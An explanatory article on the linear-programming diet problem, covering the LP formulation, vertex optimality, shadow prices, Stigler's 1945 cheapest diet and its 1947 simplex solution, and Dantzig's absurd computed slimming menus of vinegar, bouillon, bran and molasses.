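# Absurd answers from early linear programs and the diet problem

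## What a linear program is and why its answers are extreme

The diet problem is to choose how much of each food to eat so that the diet supplies enough of every nutrient at the lowest cost. The economist George Stigler published a famous version in 1945. Two years later it became the first large test of the simplex method, which the mathematician George Dantzig had just devised, and textbook authors have opened with diets ever since. Jiří Matoušek and Bernd Gärtner follow this convention in *Optimized Diet*, a section of their textbook on linear programming.

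The problem is also known for answers nobody would eat. Matoušek and Gärtner imagine a pub that has to add vitamins A and C and fibre to its dishes, using carrots, cabbage and a stock of old pickled cucumbers. The cheapest side dish is 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber. In *Diet and Other Input Models*, Fourer, Gay and Kernighan (2003) look for the cheapest week of ready-made dinners that supplies four vitamins, and get 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese. The cheapest day's food in *Linear Optimization for the Perfect Meal* (2025) costs $3.82 and includes cod liver oil and 16 grams of Steller sea lion.

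The arithmetic is correct. The macaroni supplies the vitamins, and no other mix of the eight dinners does so for less money. The answer is extreme because of the kind of problem this is, and a graph with two foods is enough to show most of the reason.

### The problem in symbols

Number the foods from 1 to n and the nutrients from 1 to m. Let xⱼ be the amount of food j in the diet, cⱼ the cost of one unit of that food, aᵢⱼ the amount of nutrient i in one unit of it, and bᵢ the amount of nutrient i that a person needs. The problem is then to

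minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≥ bᵢ for every nutrient i,

and xⱼ ≥ 0 for every food j.

A linear program is a problem of making a weighted sum as large or as small as possible under limits on other weighted sums. The sum to maximize or minimize is the objective, and each limit is a constraint. In the diet problem, the constraints also include the requirement that no food amount be negative. Without it, the best diet might contain a negative amount of carrot, which would lower the calculated cost. The diets that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible set, and a feasible diet with the lowest cost is an optimum.

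Linearity is a strong assumption here. It means that two helpings cost twice as much as one and provide twice the nutrients, and that the tenth plate of a food counts as much as the first. Real nutrition does not work quite like that. In *The Diet Problem Revisited* (1961), the economist Paul Smith conceded that some vitamins, especially the B complex, supplement one another, so a good combination lowers the amount of each that a person needs. The formula also has no term for taste or boredom.

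### Ten cups of broth and a hundred pecans

Smith's paper contains an example small enough to draw. Smith minimized calories instead of money, on the ground that the dietary trouble of the sedentary American was "opulence, or perhaps corpulence", so cⱼ is now a calorie count. There are two foods. A cup of beef broth has 30 calories, 4 grams of protein and no vitamin B1. Ten pecans have 229 calories, 3 grams of protein and 0.1 milligrams of B1. The eater needs 70 grams of protein and 1 milligram of B1 a day. With x₁ for cups of broth and x₂ for pecans in tens, the task is to

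minimize 30x₁ + 229x₂

subject to 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 70 (protein) and 0.1x₂ ≥ 1 (vitamin B1),

with x₁ and x₂ at least 0.

The possible diets can be plotted with broth on the horizontal axis and pecans on the vertical. Only the pecans contain B1, so every feasible diet has at least 100 of them, which rules out everything below a horizontal line at that height. The protein constraint rules out everything below a sloping line from 17.5 cups of broth and no pecans to about 233 pecans and no broth. The remaining region is the feasible set. It extends without limit upwards and to the right, and it has two corners. One is where the lines cross, at 10 cups of broth and 100 pecans. The other is on the vertical axis, at about 233 pecans and no broth.

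A corner of the feasible set is called a vertex. At a vertex, the diet meets certain constraints exactly, and those constraints are called binding. The protein and B1 constraints both bind where the two lines cross. At the all-pecan corner, the binding constraints are protein and the rule that broth cannot go below zero.

Diets with equal calories also lie along a straight line on this graph, and fewer calories means a parallel line closer to the origin. As the line moves towards the origin, it last touches the feasible set at 10 cups of broth and 100 pecans, which total 300 + 2,290 = 2,590 calories. The all-pecan corner has about 5,343 calories.

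That is Smith's answer, well over two litres of broth a day and a large bag of nuts. It is also surprisingly insensitive to the data. A gram of protein comes with 7.5 calories in broth and about 76 in pecans, so the best diet contains only as many pecans as the B1 constraint requires and gets the rest of its protein from broth. Even if broth had 300 calories a cup, ten times the real figure, the optimum would still be ten cups and 100 pecans. A little above 305 calories a cup, broth would disappear from the diet. No calorie count for broth makes an intermediate diet, such as five cups and 167 pecans, the single best one. At the tipping point, it only ties with both corners.

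Smith also listed a third constraint, 10 milligrams of iron, but dismissed it as redundant, meaning that any diet with enough B1 would also have enough iron. By the printed figures, this is wrong. Ten pecans have 0.8 milligrams of iron and broth has none, so 100 pecans supply only 8 milligrams, and the eater needs 125. The iron constraint therefore binds, and the B1 constraint is redundant. With iron included, the optimum is 125 pecans and just over 8 cups of broth, at about 3,106 calories. The version with only protein and B1 is still a valid linear program, and it is simpler to develop further.

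### Why some vertex is always optimal

Nobody can draw the picture for more than three foods, but it is still true that if a diet problem has an optimum, some vertex is optimal.

Suppose an optimal diet is not a vertex. Its binding constraints then leave some freedom. One can add a little of some foods and remove a little of others, in fixed proportions, or do the reverse, without breaking any constraint. Because cost is a weighted sum, it changes at a steady rate along this direction. If that rate were not zero, moving one way or the other would lower the cost, and the diet would not be optimal. So the cost stays the same, and one can keep moving until another constraint binds. This must happen in at least one of the two directions, because amounts of food cannot drop below zero. The new diet costs the same and has less freedom. After at most n such steps, no freedom is left, and the diet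 is a vertex that is still optimal.

Zhuoran Yang's course notes *LP Formulation and Geometry* and Matoušek and Gärtner's chapter *Theory of Linear Programming* both give full proofs. *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the one condition on the shape of the feasible set, which is that it must not contain a straight line that is endless in both directions. A diet problem always meets this condition, again because no amount can be negative.

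The theorem allows other optima. Sometimes a whole edge or face of the feasible set ties for best, and then mixtures of its corner diets are also optimal. But the theorem turns an infinite search into a finite one, which is how people came to solve these problems. A problem with n foods and m nutrient constraints has at most as many corners as there are ways to pick n things out of m + n. For 77 foods and nine nutrients, the size of Stigler's problem, that is about 460 billion, far too many to check individually. The simplex method avoids most of them by moving from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the objective as it goes, and it returns the first corner it reaches that has no better neighbour.

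### Why so few foods

A vertex also contains very few foods. Two lines fix a point on a flat graph, and with n foods it takes n independent binding constraints. Only m of the constraints concern nutrients, so at least n − m of the binding ones must have the form xⱼ = 0, and each of those leaves a food out of the diet. At most m foods remain. Adding foods to the list may lower the cost of the optimal diet, but a problem with m nutrient constraints and no upper bounds still has an optimal diet of at most m foods.

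Smith drew this conclusion about a larger problem with eight nutrient requirements, remarked that eight foods would put "a severe strain on the palate of the dieter", and then found an optimum with only four foods. The macaroni diet meets four vitamin requirements with one food because macaroni and cheese is the cheapest source of vitamin B2 among the eight dinners, and the 46⅔ packages that supply enough B2 also supply enough of the other three vitamins.

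Swapping foods leads to the same limit and shows more plainly why the variety disappears. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, has an example with corn at 18 cents a serving, milk at 23 cents and bread at 5 cents. The diet needs at least 5,000 units of vitamin A and 2,000 calories. It also has maximums, but they are too generous to matter. A serving of corn has 107 units of vitamin A and 72 calories. About 0.21 servings of milk and 0.71 servings of bread supply the same amounts for between 8 and 9 cents. Replacing corn with milk and bread therefore saves money, and the saving per serving never shrinks, so the cheapest menu has no corn. It is 10 servings of milk and about 12 of bread, for $2.91. Whenever a diet has more foods than nutrient constraints, some swap leaves every nutrient total unchanged. If making that swap raises the cost, making it in reverse lowers the cost.

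A person who likes corn would stop swapping at some point, but a linear program will do so only if someone expresses that preference as a number.

### What a cap does

The obvious repair is an upper bound on the amount of one item, which Matoušek and Gärtner suggest for the pickled cucumber. This reduces the amount of that item, but another can then grow to an absurd quantity, as happens with broth and pecans. If broth is capped at 3 cups, it supplies 12 grams of protein and pecans have to supply the other 58, which takes about 193 pecans. The total rises from 2,590 calories to 4,517. The cap makes the old corner infeasible, and the new optimum is at the corner where the protein line meets the cap.

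Upper bounds relax the limit on the number of foods, because a food at its cap adds a binding constraint of its own. At a vertex, at most m foods lie strictly between zero and their caps, and any number of others can be at their caps. The NEOS Guide's example caps each food at 10 servings, and its optimum is 10 servings of milk, 10 of bread and 1.94 of corn, for $3.15. Corn comes back only to fill the gap left when the two cheaper foods reach their caps. The diet with the sea lion meat includes 156.65 grams each of raw yam and boiled cardoon. Each is exactly a fifth of the day's total weight, which looks very much like a cap on the share of any one food.

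### When there is no answer

Some linear programs have no optimum, for example because their constraints contradict one another and leave the feasible set empty. Such a problem is called infeasible. In *Diet and Other Input Models*, an attempt to make the macaroni diet more bearable produced an infeasible problem. The constraints required between 2 and 10 packages of each dinner, no more than 40,000 milligrams of sodium in the week, and between 16,000 and 24,000 calories. No combination of dinners meets these limits and still supplies the vitamins. The software's last reported attempt used the whole sodium allowance but supplied only 601 of the required 700 points of vitamin B2.

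Somebody then has to choose between less B2 and more salt, since the mathematics doesn't settle it. Fourer and colleagues raised the sodium limit to 50,000 milligrams. The optimum became 10 packages each of ham, macaroni and meat loaf, 2 each of chicken, fish and turkey, 5.36 of beef and 9.31 of spaghetti. It cost $118.06, against $88.20 for macaroni alone. They call it a start toward a palatable diet, which seems fair. The solution is still a corner, because six of the eight dinners sit exactly at their minimum or maximum and the two binding nutrient constraints, B2 and sodium, determine the other two. Infeasibility remains a practical problem in planning meals with strict nutrient limits, and *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (2026) lists it as one of two persistent limitations of the classical approach.

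The opposite failure is an unbounded problem, in which the objective can improve forever. Smith noted that a dieter who wants to gain weight has this problem. If the goal is to maximize calories under the same constraints, there is no best diet, because one more pecan is always allowed unless a constraint is added for the capacity of the stomach. A problem can still have a solution when its feasible set is endless. The set for broth and pecans is endless, but calories can be minimized over it because the endless part lies in the direction of more calories.

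A linear program lacks an optimum only if it is infeasible or unbounded. Otherwise, some actual diet attains the optimum, which is not just a limit that diets approach and never reach. Dvořák (2026) proves this in *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4*, in a form that a computer has checked line by line.

### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a constraint is the change in the optimal value of the objective when the requirement rises by one unit. In the broth-and-pecans problem without the cap, one more gram of protein requires another quarter-cup of broth, so its shadow price is 7.5 calories. One more milligram of B1 requires another 100 pecans, which add 2,290 calories. Their protein replaces 7.5 cups of broth, which removes 225 calories, so the shadow price of B1 is 2,065 calories.

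Smith described such figures as calorie prices for nutrients. They also prove that the answer is optimal. At 7.5 calories per gram of protein and 2,065 per milligram of B1, the nutrients in a cup of broth are worth 30 calories and those in ten pecans are worth 229, exactly the calories that each food contains. The daily requirements are worth 70 × 7.5 + 2,065 = 2,590 calories, so any mixture of the two foods that meets them must contain at least that many. Finding the prices that give the highest such lower bound is itself a linear program, known as the dual of the first.

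A constraint with room to spare has a shadow price of zero. With broth capped at 3 cups, the 193 pecans supply nearly twice the B1 that the eater needs, so a slightly higher B1 requirement would add no calories. Protein now has a shadow price of 76 calories a gram, because every further gram has to come from pecans. The cap also has a shadow price, since each extra cup of broth allowed would save about 275 calories.

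The same thing happens with money. Dvořák works out the cheapest lunch of boiled rice and lentils with at least 30 grams of protein and 700 kilocalories. The optimum is 332 grams of rice and 234 grams of lentils for 71 cents, and a gram of protein has a shadow price of 1.4 cents. Without lentils, the cheapest lunch is 1.1 kilograms of rice for €1.02, and the shadow price of protein rises to 3.4 cents a gram. The shadow price of calories is zero because the lunch now has far more than the required 700 kilocalories.

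A shadow price holds only for small changes. In the NEOS Guide's menu, the shadow prices of the caps on milk and bread are about 7 and 11 cents a serving. At those rates, raising both caps from 10 to 11 servings would save between 18 and 19 cents. The actual saving is about 16 cents, because the amount of corn in the menu falls to zero before the milk reaches its new limit.

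## Stigler's cheapest adequate diet, 1945, and its exact solution, 1947

Stigler published "The Cost of Subsistence" in the *Journal of Farm Economics* in May 1945. He asked how cheaply a moderately active man of 154 pounds could buy an adequate diet for a year. The problem was a linear program, though he did not call it one, and he came within 25 cents of the right answer by hand.

### Nine nutrients and 77 foods

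Stigler's requirements were nine daily allowances from a 1943 report by the US National Research Council. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a tutorial for its optimization software, lists them: 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein, 0.8 grams of calcium, 12 milligrams of iron, 5,000 international units of vitamin A, 1.8 milligrams of vitamin B1, 2.7 of B2, 18 of niacin and 75 milligrams of vitamin C. Stigler took August 1939 prices for 77 foods from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and later repeated the exercise with prices from August 1944.

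Stigler listed the nutrients that a dollar's worth of each food supplied. In 1939 a dollar bought nearly 28 pounds of wheat flour, with 44,700 calories, or two and a half pounds of sirloin steak, with 2,900. Each variable is then the money spent on one food, and the objective is the sum of the variables.

Stigler doubted these data, and the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes his doubts at length. The body needs about thirteen minerals and perhaps half as many vitamins, and experts had set the official standards "perhaps prematurely and certainly very tentatively". Even among apples, an Ontario has four times as much vitamin C as a Jonathan. The price list left out nuts, fresh fish, almost all fresh fruit and many cheap vegetables, so Stigler was sure that a fuller list would lower the minimum cost, possibly by a lot. Adding missing nutrients to the requirements could only raise the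 minimum or leave it unchanged. His figure is therefore the minimum for one list of foods and one list of nutrients, and the real cost of staying healthy could have been higher or lower.

### Throwing foods out

Stigler knew of no "direct method of finding the minimum of a linear function" under linear conditions, so he began by shortening the list of foods.

The easiest foods to drop are those for which another food provides at least as much of every nutrient per dollar. By the 1939 figures, a dollar's worth of corn meal has twelve times the calories of a dollar's worth of sirloin steak, five times the protein, and at least as much of everything else on the list. Spending the steak money on corn meal would still meet every requirement, so no cheapest diet needs steak. In the same way, corn meal can replace eggs, potatoes can replace chicken, and prunes can replace butter. According to the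 notes in Debian's *stigler.mod*, a file that states the problem for a free solver, Stigler removed 62 foods because they compared badly with the other 15.

Some foods that no single food can replace can still be replaced by a mixture. Carrots are an example. Only spinach and sweet potatoes have more vitamin A per dollar, but spinach has fewer calories than carrots, and sweet potatoes have slightly less calcium and niacin. Together, though, 70 cents' worth of sweet potatoes and 30 cents' worth of navy beans contain more of all nine nutrients than a dollar's worth of carrots, so carrots can be dropped from the list. Stigler called such a mixture a "composite commodity" and reported that this process could cut the list to nine foods or fewer.

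Both kinds of elimination leave the minimum cost of the diet exactly as it was with all 77 foods. They also account for much of the lost variety, because they removed steak, eggs, chicken and butter before Stigler compared any complete diets.

The last stage was trial and error. In Lustig's interview *George Dantzig*, Dantzig quotes his own textbook, which says that Stigler examined a "handful" of the 510 ways to combine the selected foods. There are 510 ways to choose some but not all of nine things. Stigler did not claim to have found the minimum, but he gave reasons for believing that nobody could improve on his answer by more than a few dollars a year.

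### The diets of 1939 and 1944

At 1939 prices, his daily diet was about a pound of flour, three-quarters of a pound of dried navy beans, five ounces of cabbage, and an ounce of spinach, plus a can of evaporated milk about every six days. It cost $39.93 a year, or 11 cents a day.

By August 1944 the diet cost $59.88 a year, half as much again as in 1939. Navy beans and evaporated milk had become more expensive during the war and were no longer included. Collins reports in *The Stigler diet* that pancake flour and pork liver replaced them, joining wheat flour, cabbage and spinach. The diet now included roughly 700 pounds of the two flours a year, nearly two pounds a day. Neither pancake flour nor pork liver is among the 77 foods of 1939, so Stigler must have changed the list as well as the prices. The number of foods stayed at five. Bassi (1976) remarked on this when solving a version with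 16 nutrients, which needed only seven foods. Smith notes that Stigler's 1946 textbook, *The Theory of Price*, gives a still higher cost of $8 a month in 1945 prices.

Collins also argues that the diet would leave a person permanently hungry, because people tend to keep eating until about 14 percent of their food is protein, and Stigler's diet has less than 10 percent. But the beans and flour in the 1939 diet bring the total to about 136 grams of protein, or 18 percent of 3,000 calories. Collins's figure instead matches the protein requirement of 70 grams, which would supply about 9 percent.

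### What the dieticians' diets paid for

Stigler compared his diet with low-cost diets drawn up by professional dieticians, which cost two or three times as much. He thought the foods in them made it clear that they cost more because the dieticians had allowed for palatability, variety, the prestige of various foods and other cultural aspects of eating. If the ratio is right, between half and two-thirds of the money spent on a supposedly minimal diet paid for something other than the nine nutrients.

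Stigler deliberately left out taste and custom to separate the cost of meeting physical needs from the cost of everything else people expect of food. A dietician's total combines the two, so subtracting the cost of nutrition alone shows how much the rest costs. He wrote of his minimum-cost diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone", and observed that a slightly larger budget would allow much more variety.

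The distinction matters for the American poverty line, as Conversable Economist explains. In the 1960s Mollie Orshansky, who had spent years studying family budgets, suggested setting the line at three times the cost of a low-cost adequate diet, because the average family then spent a third of its income on food. Any allowance for variety in that diet is therefore multiplied by three. A diet that costs twice as much as Stigler's gives a poverty line twice as high. Stigler's calculation shows that someone has to decide how much of the difference a poor family is entitled to, but it cannot determine the answer.

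Stigler's explanation of the difference is less certain than the difference itself, because he inferred it from looking at the dieticians' menus. Some of the extra money may have bought a margin of safety or nutrients that were not among the nine. His explanation can be tested by adding taste requirements to the linear program and seeing how much the minimum cost rises, as later researchers did.

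### Nine clerks and 77 columns

Dantzig came to the diet problem from military planning. After the war he stayed at the Pentagon to find ways to mechanize the Air Force's plans, which staff had been working out by hand. He proposed the simplex method in August 1947 and needed a real problem to try it on.

In his 1990 essay "The Diet Problem", which Conversable Economist quotes, Dantzig recalled that Marvin Hoffenberg suggested a problem of Jerry Cornfield's as a test. Several years earlier, the Army had asked Cornfield for a low-cost diet that would meet a soldier's nutritional needs. Cornfield had the data but could not find the cheapest diet. Dantzig asked who else had worked on the question and learned of Stigler's paper, which he found "quite remarkable". In Dantzig's account, Cornfield's and Stigler's efforts were separate, and the test used Stigler's data. Some short histories treat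 the two efforts as one. *Linear programming duality*, a notebook for a course in mathematical economics, describes Stigler as taking on the Army's problem.

Jack Laderman ran the test in the fall of 1947 at the Mathematical Tables Project of the National Bureau of Standards. Dantzig described the problem as nine equations in 77 unknowns, with one equation for each nutrient and one unknown for each food. But a requirement such as "at least 70 grams of protein" becomes an equation only if one subtracts the surplus above 70 grams, which is another unknown. Smith includes the nine surpluses and counts 86 unknowns.

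The simplex method moves from one corner to the next by checking, for each food outside the current diet, whether spending a dollar on it would save more than a dollar on the foods already there. If so, the method adds that food and increases its amount until another food, or the surplus of some nutrient, falls to zero.

Much of this work can be done separately for each food, so Laderman gave each of nine clerks eight or nine of the 77 columns of figures. They used hand-operated desk calculators and a separate work sheet for each round, and took about 120 man-days, or a little over 13 days each. Laderman then joined the sheets into one large sheet that the group called the Table Cloth. Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote the founding book on game theory with John von Neumann, wrote that he would like to come down from Princeton to see the Table Cloth, which later disappeared.

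Dantzig called this the first large-scale computation in the field. An IBM 701 repeated it in 12 minutes in 1953, according to *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), an announcement from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The solver in *Linear programming duality* takes 0.03 seconds. It begins by discarding 47 of the 77 foods, much as Stigler did, and finishes in five steps.

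The clerks' answer was $39.69 a year. Stigler had missed the true minimum by 24 cents.

Modern solvers find a minimum of $39.66. The three-cent difference from $39.69 seems to come from the number of days counted in a year. Google multiplies the daily cost by 365, while Debian's file uses 365.25, which gives exactly $39.69. Dantzig's textbook describes these amounts as 1945 dollars, which must be a mistake, since the prices date from August 1939.

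### What the exact answer contained

Here is Stigler's 1939 diet, as recorded in Debian's file, beside the optimum from Google's solver. The amounts are for a year, and those for the optimum are calculated from Google's spending and price figures.

| Food | Stigler's diet | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb, $13.33 | 299 lb, $10.77 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb, $16.80 | 378 lb, $22.28 |
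| Cabbage | 111 lb, $4.11 | 111 lb, $4.09 |
| Spinach | 23 lb, $1.85 | 23 lb, $1.83 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans, $3.84 | none |
| Beef liver | none | 2.6 lb, $0.69 |
| Total | $39.93 | $39.66 |

Solving the problem exactly did not make Stigler's dull diet more appetizing. The optimum also has five foods, and it is slightly more monotonous. Flour and beans supply about 99 percent of its calories, compared with about 96 percent in Stigler's diet. It includes only a tenth of an ounce of liver a day.

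The optimal diet has five foods because five requirements bind. It supplies exactly the required calories, calcium, vitamin A, B2 and vitamin C. It has about twice the required protein, five times the iron, and more than enough B1 and niacin, so those four requirements don't affect the answer. Flour has the most calories per dollar of all 77 foods, cabbage the most vitamin C, spinach the most vitamin A and liver the most B2. Navy beans rank first only in protein and iron, which are already in surplus, but they provide plenty of both calcium and calories. Cheddar cheese has more calcium per dollar but only about a quarter of the calories.

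Multiplied by the requirements, the shadow prices divide the $39.66 into about $16 for B2, between $9 and $10 each for calories and calcium, about $4 for vitamin C and less than a dollar for vitamin A. At these prices, the nutrients in a dollar's worth of evaporated milk are worth just under 96 cents, so the diet excludes it. Evaporated milk would have been included if it had cost 6.4 cents a can instead of 6.7.

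Stigler's choice of milk over liver was therefore very close to optimal. His diet meets the same five requirements to within 1 percent, so it lies almost at a corner of the feasible set, adjacent to the optimal one. Solving exactly for the amounts of his five foods gives a cost of $39.80. About half of his excess cost therefore came from the amounts, and the other half came from choosing milk instead of liver, which the simplex method would have corrected in one step.

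Published accounts disagree about what the clerks found. *Stigler's diet problem*, an encyclopedia entry by Gass and Harris (2001), lists the same five foods as the table. Smith (1961) gives ten for the diet found by the simplex method: the five in Stigler's diet plus corn meal, peanut butter, lard, potatoes and beef liver. This cannot be right, because nine constraints allow at most nine foods, as Smith says in the same paragraph. The shadow prices also rule out Smith's list. At those prices, a dollar's worth of potatoes contains nutrients worth about 66 cents, corn meal 51, lard 37 and peanut butter 30, so adding any of them raises the cost of the diet. The encyclopedia entry also matches the solver runs by Google and in *Linear programming duality*. It is unclear where Smith's list came from.

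### A correct answer to a narrow question

The diet is barely edible because the formula has no term for taste. Stigler left taste out deliberately, since he wanted the cost of nutrition alone. The result he needed was the $39.93, and the beans and flour were the working behind it. Requiring variety would have added back some of the cost he was trying to separate. A gap in an optimizer's instructions matters only if the person asking wanted something the formula left out, so the omission of taste was not a flaw here.

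The incomplete list of nutrients is a more serious problem. Stigler wanted the diet to be adequate, but he measured adequacy by only nine allowances, and minimizing cost removes any food that isn't needed to meet them. A varied diet probably supplies some of the unlisted nutrients anyway, but five foods chosen for their calories, calcium and three vitamins would supply them only by luck. Stigler said openly that the standards were incomplete, and $39.93 may not have bought an adequate diet. Later solutions addressed this by including more nutrients.

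Cornfield's problem had the same mathematics as Stigler's, but the Army meant to feed the diet to its soldiers. A pound of dried beans a day for every man would have been a bad answer, however cheap. Anyone who plans to serve the diet has to put acceptability into the constraints or the objective.

Stigler remarked on the low price of variety, and the shadow prices are consistent with this for some foods. Starting from the exact optimum, spending a dollar a year on evaporated milk raises the total cost of the diet by only 4 cents, because the milk replaces 96 cents' worth of other food. The increase is about 23 cents for cheddar cheese, 32 for fresh milk and 34 for potatoes, but it is 92 cents for sirloin steak, which replaces little other food. These rates hold only for small amounts.

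## Dantzig's slimming diet: vinegar, bouillon, bran and molasses

Some years after the clerks finished with Stigler's data, George Dantzig set up a diet problem to plan his own meals, because his doctor had told him to lose weight. He was by then working in California at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and used its early electronic computer, the IBM 701, to solve the problem. On successive days, the resulting menus included 500 gallons of vinegar, 200 bouillon cubes, two pounds of bran and two pounds of blackstrap molasses.

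Dantzig told the story decades later, in the same 1990 essay where he recalled the clerks' work. The account below is based on Conversable Economist's long quotations of the episode.

### A measure of fullness

Dantzig wanted more variety in his version of Stigler's problem, so he had data on over 500 foods punched into cards. He limited the diet to fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Since he wasn't trying to save money, he needed a new objective. He reasoned that "the trouble with a diet is that one's always hungry", so the program should maximize the feeling of being full.

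Food tables don't list how filling each food is, so after much thought Dantzig used each food's weight minus the weight of the water in it. This dry weight was a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a person really wants.

Let wⱼ be the dry weight of one unit of food j and kⱼ its calories. The problem is then to

maximize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

subject to k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ ≤ 1,500,

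with the same kind of nutrient minimums as before, and no negative amounts. Calories were a minimum in Stigler's problem and are a maximum here. Without that maximum the problem would be unbounded, because more food always means more dry weight.

The quoted passages don't explain why Dantzig subtracted the water, but there is an obvious reason to do so. Water has weight but no calories, so if the objective were total weight, the "best" diet would contain an infinite amount of it.

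Dantzig's colleague Ray Fulkerson, known for his work on network flows, thought the plan was crazy. In his view, people in their field solved models to produce schedules "for others to follow, not for ourselves". Matoušek and Gärtner similarly write in *Optimized Diet* that few people can formulate exactly what they expect from their own diet, and that it is apparently much easier to do so for someone else's.

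### Four menus

On the chosen day, Dantzig told Anne to cook whatever diet the 701 computed, starting that evening. He had not called by five o'clock, so she phoned him to ask what to make. He read her the list of foods and amounts. She found it "a bit weird but conceivable" and asked if that was all, but the diet also contained 500 gallons of vinegar.

Anne laughed, and Dantzig looked for a mistake. His data source described vinegar as a very weak acid and gave its water content as zero, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list.

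The next day's menu seemed plausible except for 200 bouillon cubes. Anne asked whether Dantzig was trying to "corner the bullion market". He tried four cubes in a cup of hot water at breakfast to see how many he could manage, and had to spit it out. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements did not limit salt. The doctor replied that there was no need, since most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig then set an upper bound of three cubes a day.

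The next menu included two pounds of bran. Anne doubted that he would even make it to the hospital after eating that much. She offered to buy finely milled bran but allow him at most a couple of cupfuls a day, so he put an upper bound on bran as well. The menu after that was almost identical, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses, the dark syrup left over from sugar refining, replaced the bran.

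At that point Anne had had enough. She told Dantzig that she had been studying the menus, that they contained some good ideas, and that she was putting him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds. The menus were apparently of some use to her, but Dantzig does not identify the ideas she borrowed, so it is hard to know how much the computer helped.

### Why one odd food replaced another

The sequence is easier to understand if calories are the only constraint. Each food then matters only for its recorded dry weight per calorie, wⱼ/kⱼ. If r is the highest such ratio on the list, a 1,500-calorie diet can contain at most 1,500r grams of dry weight, and it reaches that limit when all its calories come from the food with that ratio.

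Banning that food shifts all the calories to the food with the next-highest ratio. Capping it has almost the same effect, just as capping the broth in Smith's example led to more pecans. Three bouillon cubes have only about 18 calories, which leaves nearly the whole allowance for something else.

Modern data allow a rough check of whether this explains Dantzig's menus. For each of the four foods, the table shows the ratio, the most he could eat within 1,500 calories if he ate nothing else, and the amount in his story.

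| Food | Dry grams per calorie | Most that fits into 1,500 calories | Dantzig's amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar, recorded as having no water | 4.8 | 1.9 gallons | 500 gallons |
| Bouillon cubes | 0.57 | 245 cubes | 200 cubes |
| Wheat bran | 0.42 | 1.5 pounds | 2 pounds |
| Blackstrap molasses | 0.30 | 1.4 pounds | 2 pounds |

The foods' order by dry weight per calorie matches the story. The vinegar figure combines Dantzig's mistaken water content with the 21 calories per 100 grams in GetFoodFacts' *Vinegar*, which uses data from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). HappyForks' *Soup · beef broth · cubed · dry* lists bouillon cubes at 170 calories and 3.3 grams of water per 100 grams, and HappyForks lists bran at 216 calories and 9.9 grams of water. The molasses figure comes from Gebhardt and Thomas's USDA bulletin *Nutritive Value of Foods* (2002), which lists a 20-gram tablespoon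 at 47 calories and 29 percent water. An international table from the FAO, the UN's food agency, puts molasses slightly higher, at about 0.33 grams of dry weight per calorie.

In all four foods, some of the weight supplies few or no calories. Carbohydrate and protein have about 4 calories per gram, or 0.25 grams per calorie, and fat has about 9, or 0.11 grams per calorie. Refined sugar has a ratio of 0.26. A food can have a much higher ratio only if part of its recorded dry weight supplies little energy.

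In bouillon, that part is mostly salt. RecipeTips' *Nutrition Information for Soup, beef broth, cubed, dry* lists 59 grams of ash, the minerals left after burning, in what appears to be a 100-gram portion. In bran it is fibre, which makes up 43 of every 100 grams. A cup of molasses has about 233 grams of dry matter, of which 199 grams are carbohydrate, and the rest includes a good deal of calcium and potassium. In the vinegar, it was water that the data source did not count as water.

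This is only an illustration, because Dantzig's diet also had to meet nutrient requirements. Each binding requirement has a shadow price, measured here in grams of dry weight, so a food can enter the diet by supplying a scarce nutrient even if its ratio is modest. That probably matters most for molasses. By Gebhardt and Thomas's figures, the ratio is 0.33 for a head of iceberg lettuce, 0.42 for unsweetened cocoa powder and 0.55 for soy sauce. If calories had been the only constraint and these foods had been on Dantzig's list, all three would have ranked above molasses.

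Dantzig thought that molasses replaced bran because their nutrients were "quite similar", which is partly true. RecipeTips' *Nutrition Information for Wheat bran, crude* gives bran 10 milligrams of iron and about 1,200 of potassium, apparently per 100 grams. The same weight of molasses has about 17 milligrams of iron and 2,500 of potassium. But bran has 15 grams of protein and 13 milligrams of niacin, while molasses has no protein and only about 1 milligram of niacin. Molasses could replace bran as a source of iron, but other foods would have had to supply the missing protein and niacin.

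The ratio for bouillon also depends on the product. Gebhardt and Thomas list a packet of bouillon powder with 14 calories in 6 grams, which gives a ratio of 0.42, the same as bran and clearly lower than the cubes.

Each of Dantzig's repairs also lowered the best possible score. With these figures and calories as the only constraint, a diet of 245 bouillon cubes scores 853 grams of dry weight. Three cubes and as much bran as the calories allow score about 629. If a couple of cupfuls of bran is about 100 grams, capping bran at that amount and filling up on molasses lowers the score to about 483. The two caps together reduce the calculated "fullness" by more than two-fifths, but Dantzig lost nothing he wanted, since the all-bouillon diet would not have left anyone feeling pleasantly full.

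### A wrong number, a missing limit and a poor objective

Vinegar got into the diet because the data listed its water content as zero, when distilled vinegar is about 95 percent water. With the right water content, its ratio falls from 4.8 to about 0.24, slightly below sugar's. Gebhardt and Thomas's figure of 2 calories per tablespoon would make it 0.43, but they round to whole calories, which can change such a small number a lot. With either figure, vinegar would no longer beat bouillon, and the model would need no special rule about it.

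Dantzig removed the vinegar instead of correcting the figure. This was a quick fix for vinegar, but it left any other errors in the cards. With over 500 foods and several figures for each, some of the figures were probably wrong. An optimizer tends to select foods that look much better than they are because of an error, so one such error can determine the whole diet, even if it would barely change the average of a large table. Errors that make a food look worse usually go unnoticed because the food stays out of the diet.

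Vinegar is also hard to record accurately. According to the USDA notes in Versatile Vinegar's *White Distilled Vinegar USDA Values* (2017), it contains 5 percent acetic acid, the listed components do not add up to 100 percent, and the calorie figure includes the acid. Someone compiling a table who didn't allow for the acid could easily get the calories wrong as well as the water.

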